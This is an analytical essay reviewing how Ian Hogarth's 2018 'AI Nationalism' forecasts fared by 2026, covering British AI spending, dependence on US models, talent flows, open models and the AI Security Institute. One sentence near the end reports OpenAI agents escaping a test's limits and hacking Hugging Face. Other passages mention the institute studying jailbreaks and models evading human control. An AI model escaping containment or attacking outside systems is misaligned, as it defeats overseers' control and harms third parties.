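There is other money. The 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion for AI until the end of the decade, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added several items that October:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
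- £130 million for two cyber defence projects
- £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies

Even if none of these sums overlap, Britain is spending less than £1 billion a year, about 2% of what Hogarth suggested. Koopman's *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (2026) notes that technology executives have asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, for £20 billion.

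### Could a smaller state compete?

Hogarth argued that smaller states could compete, assuming computing bills of hundreds of millions. Those bills have since grown into the billions. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Epoch also estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $500 million. Developers keep the costs of their 2026 models secret, but those costs are almost certainly higher.

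A rich country of Britain's size could pay for one such training run, or even the machines. Epoch estimated that the hardware in Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, had cost $7 billion by early 2025, when it held about 200,000 AI chips. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened that year in Bristol, has about 5,400. The European Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, about half the number Colossus had in early 2025.

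A smaller state would find it harder to keep up year after year. Hogarth's £45 billion is about $60 billion, and Meta, the smallest spender of the four, plans to invest at least $135 billion in 2026. His claim was reasonable in 2018, but it is now true only in the weaker sense that a smaller state can afford to stay some distance behind. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made even that look inexpensive in December 2024, when it reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost $5.6 million. However, that figure left out earlier research and the purchase of the chips, and DeepSeek could draw on a far larger pool of engineers than Singapore or Canada can.

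### Customers and clients

The case that countries without domestic champions are becoming AI client states grew much stronger in June 2026, when allied governments learned that Washington could cut off their access overnight. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Martin's *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026) describes the order as a major escalation in Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration, so the aim may not have been to put pressure on other countries. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public.

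British MPs drew that lesson within weeks. The House of Commons science committee warned that researchers could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026), and asked for an overall plan for technological sovereignty. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, also warned that Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer", in a letter sent to the AI minister in July and reported in October. Hogarth had used almost the same words in 2018, when he contrasted the home of the big AI companies with "just a customer state". Koopman reports that the council wanted the government to decide where dependence is acceptable, put one official in charge of coordinating investment, and try out British models in health care and national security. It did not propose giving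 up foreign systems. The trade body UKAI went further and warned of a "vassal state", according to Woollacott's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (2026), though it has an interest in government support for its industry.

In the forecast that Hogarth took from Kai-Fu Lee, dependent countries also accept political terms, and there is some evidence of this too. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed exporting American chips, models and applications as a package to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and an executive order that July set up a programme to do it, with government loans and guarantees. The plan's stated reason was that such countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones as part of a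 deal on AI data centres. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home.

Money therefore flowed to the country supplying the AI, whereas Lee had imagined that country paying welfare subsidies to the countries that depended on it. He was more accurate about tax. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That December, American officials suspended a technology agreement with Britain, and their complaints included Britain's own digital services tax. Neither case was only about AI, but both show how hard it is for a country to tax the foreign companies it depends on.

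Britain's latest plans reduce this dependence only slightly. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits for American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than three times the extra money for the Sovereign AI Fund. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that a business can host its own data and run downloaded models, but remains strategically dependent if foreign companies own the most capable ones. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends building national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage, which is close to what Hogarth called AI patriotism.

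Lee's forecast partly held. Most countries rely on American or Chinese AI, and a few have accepted explicit terms for it.

### Where the researchers went

States did compete for talent, as Hogarth expected, though the United States often undermined its own efforts. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners, if the worker was outside the country. The next month China introduced its K visa for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without a job offer. Britain's Global Talent Fund, set up in 2025 to bring in 60 to 80 researchers and their teams across all sciences, was worth £54 million, less than Meta was reportedly offering individual AI researchers.

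China also tried to stop AI workers and founders from leaving. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and other outlets reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. During the review of Meta's purchase of Manus, China barred two of the startup's founders from leaving the country, according to the *Financial Times*. Hogarth's list of state actions covers only companies and includes no restrictions on workers' travel.

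Researchers did shift towards China, mostly because more of them started there and stayed. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Among the top fifth, the share working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share in China rose from 11% to 28%. These figures predate the visa measures and exclude researchers who do not publish. A study at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

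There has been no mass return of researchers from America. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still in the country in 2025. But Stanford's *AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. The decline began years before the visa fee, so the fee cannot explain most of it.

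Hogarth left open whether AI depended on a few exceptional people or on a large supply of competent engineers. Companies' hiring suggests they believe the first, but China's progress is better evidence for the second. If the second is right, the advantage goes to large countries, as Hogarth said it would.

### Secrecy and open models

Hogarth was partly right that leading Western laboratories would stop publishing some key research to keep it from malicious actors. They did withhold research, but first and mainly for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Google DeepMind had published much of the research behind today's language models, but the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that it was holding back some papers on generative AI for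 six months so that competitors could not benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic limited access to their cryptography findings, which is the clearest case of withholding on security grounds.

Hogarth did not foresee that China would become the main source of open models. In 2018 he wondered whether China was publishing all its research. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, along with a paper on how the company had trained it. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have also released strong open-weight models. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to do this, because free models win users abroad who might not trust a service hosted in China.

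The AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The estimate covers only one kind of skill, and the real gap is wider if laboratories have stronger unreleased models. Still, a lead of a few months means secrecy has delayed the spread of dangerous abilities but not prevented it. Open models also weaken the client state forecast, since no government can withdraw a model that another country has already downloaded.

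OpenAI, which Hogarth praised as a non-profit and a step towards AI as a public good, became more commercial. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing, with a cap on investors' returns. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's, and the right to appoint the company's board. Hogarth had seen in DeepMind's case that an independent laboratory could hardly pay for its own computing, but he did not apply this to OpenAI, which had the same problem.

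### AI as a political priority

Hogarth predicted that AI policy would become "the single most important area of government policy". It is now a major issue, but it has not displaced the older ones. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, children's use of chatbots and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups in favour of safety rules did well, which makes strong legislation much more likely. But elections show voters' priorities, and a government can rank AI higher than voters do.

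Budgets are a better test of governments' priorities. Britain made AI a prominent part of its October 2026 Budget, but it spends only a tiny fraction as much on AI each year as on defence or health. Changes to government departments provide mixed evidence. In July Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among three others, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (2026). A week earlier, the department had asked for evidence on whether Britain should have a position on data sovereignty. By the standard set earlier, AI has become one of a few top priorities, and the prediction partly held.

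### Did rivalry speed AI up?

AI progress has quickened since 2018, but causes other than national rivalry could explain it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and staff, and would probably have spent heavily even if China had no AI industry. States directly provided roughly a tenth of the money, which looks too little to explain much of the acceleration. Rivalry could still speed AI up indirectly, if fear of China persuades American officials to approve power plants faster or regulate less.

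Rivalry also slows AI down. Chip controls made training harder for Chinese companies, and the June 2026 order took two of the most capable models offline for everyone. But the controls may also have sped AI up by pushing DeepSeek and others to find more efficient methods, which they then published for American companies to copy. To determine whether rivalry speeds AI up or slows it down overall, a researcher would have to know which investments and discoveries depended on fear of another state. Executives' statements about this are poor evidence, because executives have a reason to bring up China whenever they want something from the US government. Google, for example, brought up China when it fought to keep Chrome.

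## How the essay was received and what Hogarth did in government

The first readers of *AI Nationalism* to respond in print accepted its forecast and argued about details. Clifford, who was not a neutral judge because Hogarth thanks him in the essay, called his disagreement mild. Hogarth had assumed that Labour under Jeremy Corbyn would take no interest in owning AI companies. Clifford had heard from people close to the leadership that they were taking radical ideas about technology seriously, and he thought influencing them might be unusually valuable. In November 2019, Labour promised to nationalise BT's broadband network and to tax technology multinationals to help pay for it, but the plan did not cover AI companies, and the party lost the election a month later. Clifford also pointed out that the Baruch Plan had failed.

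*AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, a Russian International Affairs Council article from later in 2018, credits Hogarth with making the term "AI nationalism" popular. It adds the term "AI nationalization", which it uses to mean a state pooling its resources with those of private companies for military and economic advantage. This describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic better than state ownership does, but it is so broad that it might include an ordinary defence contract.

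The article's best argument is that business ties between rival countries cause AI nationalism, because a government that finds its vital technology entangled with a rival's will try to separate the two. Hogarth had counted such ties against his own thesis. Later events support the article, since Washington restricted investment in both directions and China undid Meta's purchase of Manus. The article also predicted limits on technology exports and on the movement of talent, neither of which was on Hogarth's list. Its longer-term forecasts were wilder, and it described a third world war as the most probable result of the arms race.

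Later critics objected to the nationalism itself. In *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?* (2021), Kerry McInerney, writing as Kerry Mackereth, argued that talk of a race with China revives old racist and imperial ideas. European empires had treated machines as proof of racial superiority, and Western writers had long portrayed Asian peoples as a "Yellow Peril". She found both habits in the 2021 report of an American commission on AI and national security, which described the competition as one of values. She took only a definition from Hogarth, and her criticism fits the commission better than him, since he worried about dependence on American companies as well as Chinese ones. However, his advice was for smaller countries that were already rich, and he offered none for poorer ones such as Zimbabwe.

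Susan Aaronson, a scholar of trade policy at George Washington University, argued in 2025 that AI nationalist policies can breach trade rules and reduce trust between countries. She uses "AI nationalism" only for policies that hamper other countries' AI, intentionally or not, and excludes those that build up a country's own AI. Hogarth also called nationalism dangerous, so she and McInerney disagree mostly with the policies he predicted and less with him. Aaronson does cast doubt on the AI patriotism he favoured for smaller countries. A minister who blocks a foreign investor for defensive reasons may be a nationalist by her definition, even if Orwell's would make the minister a patriot. Her definition is easier to apply because other governments can observe a policy's effects but have to guess at the motives behind it.

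*It's Time to Move Past AI Nationalism*, a forecast in *Wired*, predicted that world leaders would turn towards cooperation in 2025. They mostly did not. At a summit in Paris that February, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on AI that China signed, and in July the White House published a plan for "winning the race". The best evidence for the forecast is that the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in August.

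### From the Financial Times to the taskforce

By 2023 Hogarth was more worried about a race between companies than one between states. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, which the *Financial Times* published on 13 April, he warned that a few laboratories were trying to build superintelligent systems without knowing how to make them safe. He owned a small stake in one of those laboratories, Anthropic, and wrote that he could no longer invest in startups that added to the race. He proposed an "Island", a highly secure facility that would be the only legal place to build such systems. Companies could sell the results only after the builders had proved them safe. This proposal was the closest he came to writing more about a modern Baruch Plan, as he had promised in 2018.

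On 24 April the British government announced £100 million of initial funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The government said the taskforce would build Britain's "sovereign" capabilities in these models, bring the models into public services and make sure they were safe. These aims were close to those of *AI Nationalism*, but the government set them before it appointed Hogarth as chair in June.

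The emphasis then moved to safety. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even them". The meeting took place in late May, a month after the government announced the taskforce, so it explains the move to safety better than it explains the institute's origin.

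| Name | From | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | British capability, use in public services, and safety |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 | Research on the risks of the most capable models |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Testing models before and after release |
| AI Security Institute | February 2025 | The same testing, with more emphasis on crime and national security |

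When the government created the AI Safety Institute, it left the work on British AI capability and public services with the technology department. So Hogarth ran the part of the original brief least related to AI nationalism.

The institute's staff study how a model could help a malicious user, for example with hacking or making biological weapons, and how easily someone could get around its safeguards. They also study whether models might evade human control. They report their findings to the developer, which decides what to change. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most leading laboratories had not yet let the institute test models before release, but by the end of that year the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its American counterpart.

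The headline of Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) presented the institute's last change of name as a retreat from safety. SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* reports that the institute would concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. The emphasis did change, but the institute still researches how to control a model that does not behave as its developers intended. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

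### Hogarth's shareholdings

Hogarth had to give up investments in the companies he would be testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his shares in Anthropic and in two AI safety and security startups, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials did not consider it within the taskforce's scope. He arranged not to profit personally from his stake in Stability AI, which makes image generators.

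The sale price was the value of the shares in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, regardless of what they were worth on the day of sale. This rule stopped him from profiting from any rise in value that his own work in government had helped to cause. It probably cost him a great deal. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in the spring of 2023, and its planned stock market listing could value it at $2 trillion, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

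Hogarth remained a partner at the venture capital firm Plural and chair of Phasecraft, a quantum software company. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies within the institute's scope, to withdraw from government purchasing decisions that involved his holdings, and not to share what he learned as the institute's chair with his outside interests. These promises are harder for outsiders to check than a sale of shares.

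### Who chairs the institute now

Hogarth was probably still chair of the AI Security Institute in mid-2026, but it is unclear whether he holds the post in December 2026. The register of his interests, last updated in February 2025, gives his term as ending on 9 December 2025, but the institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026. The page may have been out of date, though it correctly listed Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director.

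Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, replaced Beaumont in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). In September the Cabinet Office announced that Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, would become vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The announcement did not name the chair, and the government does not appear to have announced a new term for Hogarth or a successor. The AI Taskforce that the prime minister set up in July 2026, chaired by Lord Vallance, is a separate body.

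### A seat without a champion

The institute gave Britain a say in how the world governs AI, at a lower cost than the approach Hogarth had recommended. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, about 0.15% of the defence budget, which Hogarth had suggested as a yardstick. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said other countries asked to learn from the institute's work after it showed in April that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

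This success supports Hogarth's argument that a few experts can matter more than a country's size. The institute's scientific leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. DeepMind's decision to stay in London under Google's ownership probably helped, which suggests that a laboratory's location can matter as much as its ownership. Of the nine state actions Hogarth listed, the institute's work is closest to helping set standards. It does not fund or protect British AI companies.

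But the institute has no power to demand a model, delay its release or fine its developer. When the government created the institute, it said the institute was not a regulator, and developers still choose whether to give it access. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had access. The government replied that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

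The cause was a White House request that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. One official justified the policy to *Politico* by saying, "Because they're American companies".

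Britain had its access back by 12 October, after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. But Narayan warned that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The dispute is good evidence for Hogarth's original advice, because expertise alone gave Britain access that another government could suspend with a request. A domestic champion such as an independent DeepMind would have solved only part of the problem, since it could have shown the institute its own models but not Anthropic's. It would, however, have given ministers something to offer Washington in return.

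Some British politicians want AI companies to be bound by law instead of relying on their goodwill. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for legislation grew louder. A British law could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, but it would have less force if the company or the American government was willing to keep the model out of the British market.

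### Cooperation between states

The summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 came closest to starting the cooperation that Hogarth hoped would follow the nationalist years. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as tomsmilton notes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to keep working together on the risks, but the declaration set no limits on any country or company.

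On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies agreed on testing models before release. China was not part of the agreement. Two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its controls on chip sales to China. Cooperation and nationalism were growing at the same time, whereas Hogarth had expected one to follow the other.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, *Axios* reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay under human control. This is more encouraging than the Bletchley declaration in one respect, because the two countries with the most capable models are talking directly. It is still far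 from the world organisation that Hogarth wanted, since neither government has offered to share its technology or accept inspection.

Britain also has no seat in those talks between the United States and China, despite its expertise. It was able to invite both countries to Bletchley because it was the host. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but only if both countries join the effort.

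### Did the essay change policy?

There is little direct evidence that the essay influenced governments. Several of the measures it predicted were under way before Hogarth published it. The British government had proposed stronger screening of foreign investment in October 2017, and members of Congress had introduced the American investment bill that November. When the British government appointed Hogarth in 2023, it mentioned his *State of AI* reports, and his recent *Financial Times* article was more relevant to the job than his 2018 essay on national rivalry.

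If the essay influenced government policy, it most plausibly did so through Clifford. He helped to organise the Bletchley summit, and in January 2025 he wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called for British "national champions" in AI and a unit to secure a British stake in the most advanced systems. The government accepted both ideas. They resemble Hogarth's recommendations, but Clifford had been discussing AI nationalism before the essay came out, and by 2025 politicians in many countries wanted the same things.

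Clifford's later career also illustrates a difficulty with relying on a small pool of experts, because the people who understand AI well enough to advise a government are often the ones AI companies want to hire. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. He resigned as chair within days, and McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah's committee that Clifford would stay until November under rules that kept him out of decisions affecting Anthropic.

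Hogarth's influence on vocabulary is easier to show. The Russian article and McInerney both took the term "AI nationalism" from him, and in January 2024 *The Economist* used the phrase "the era of AI nationalism".
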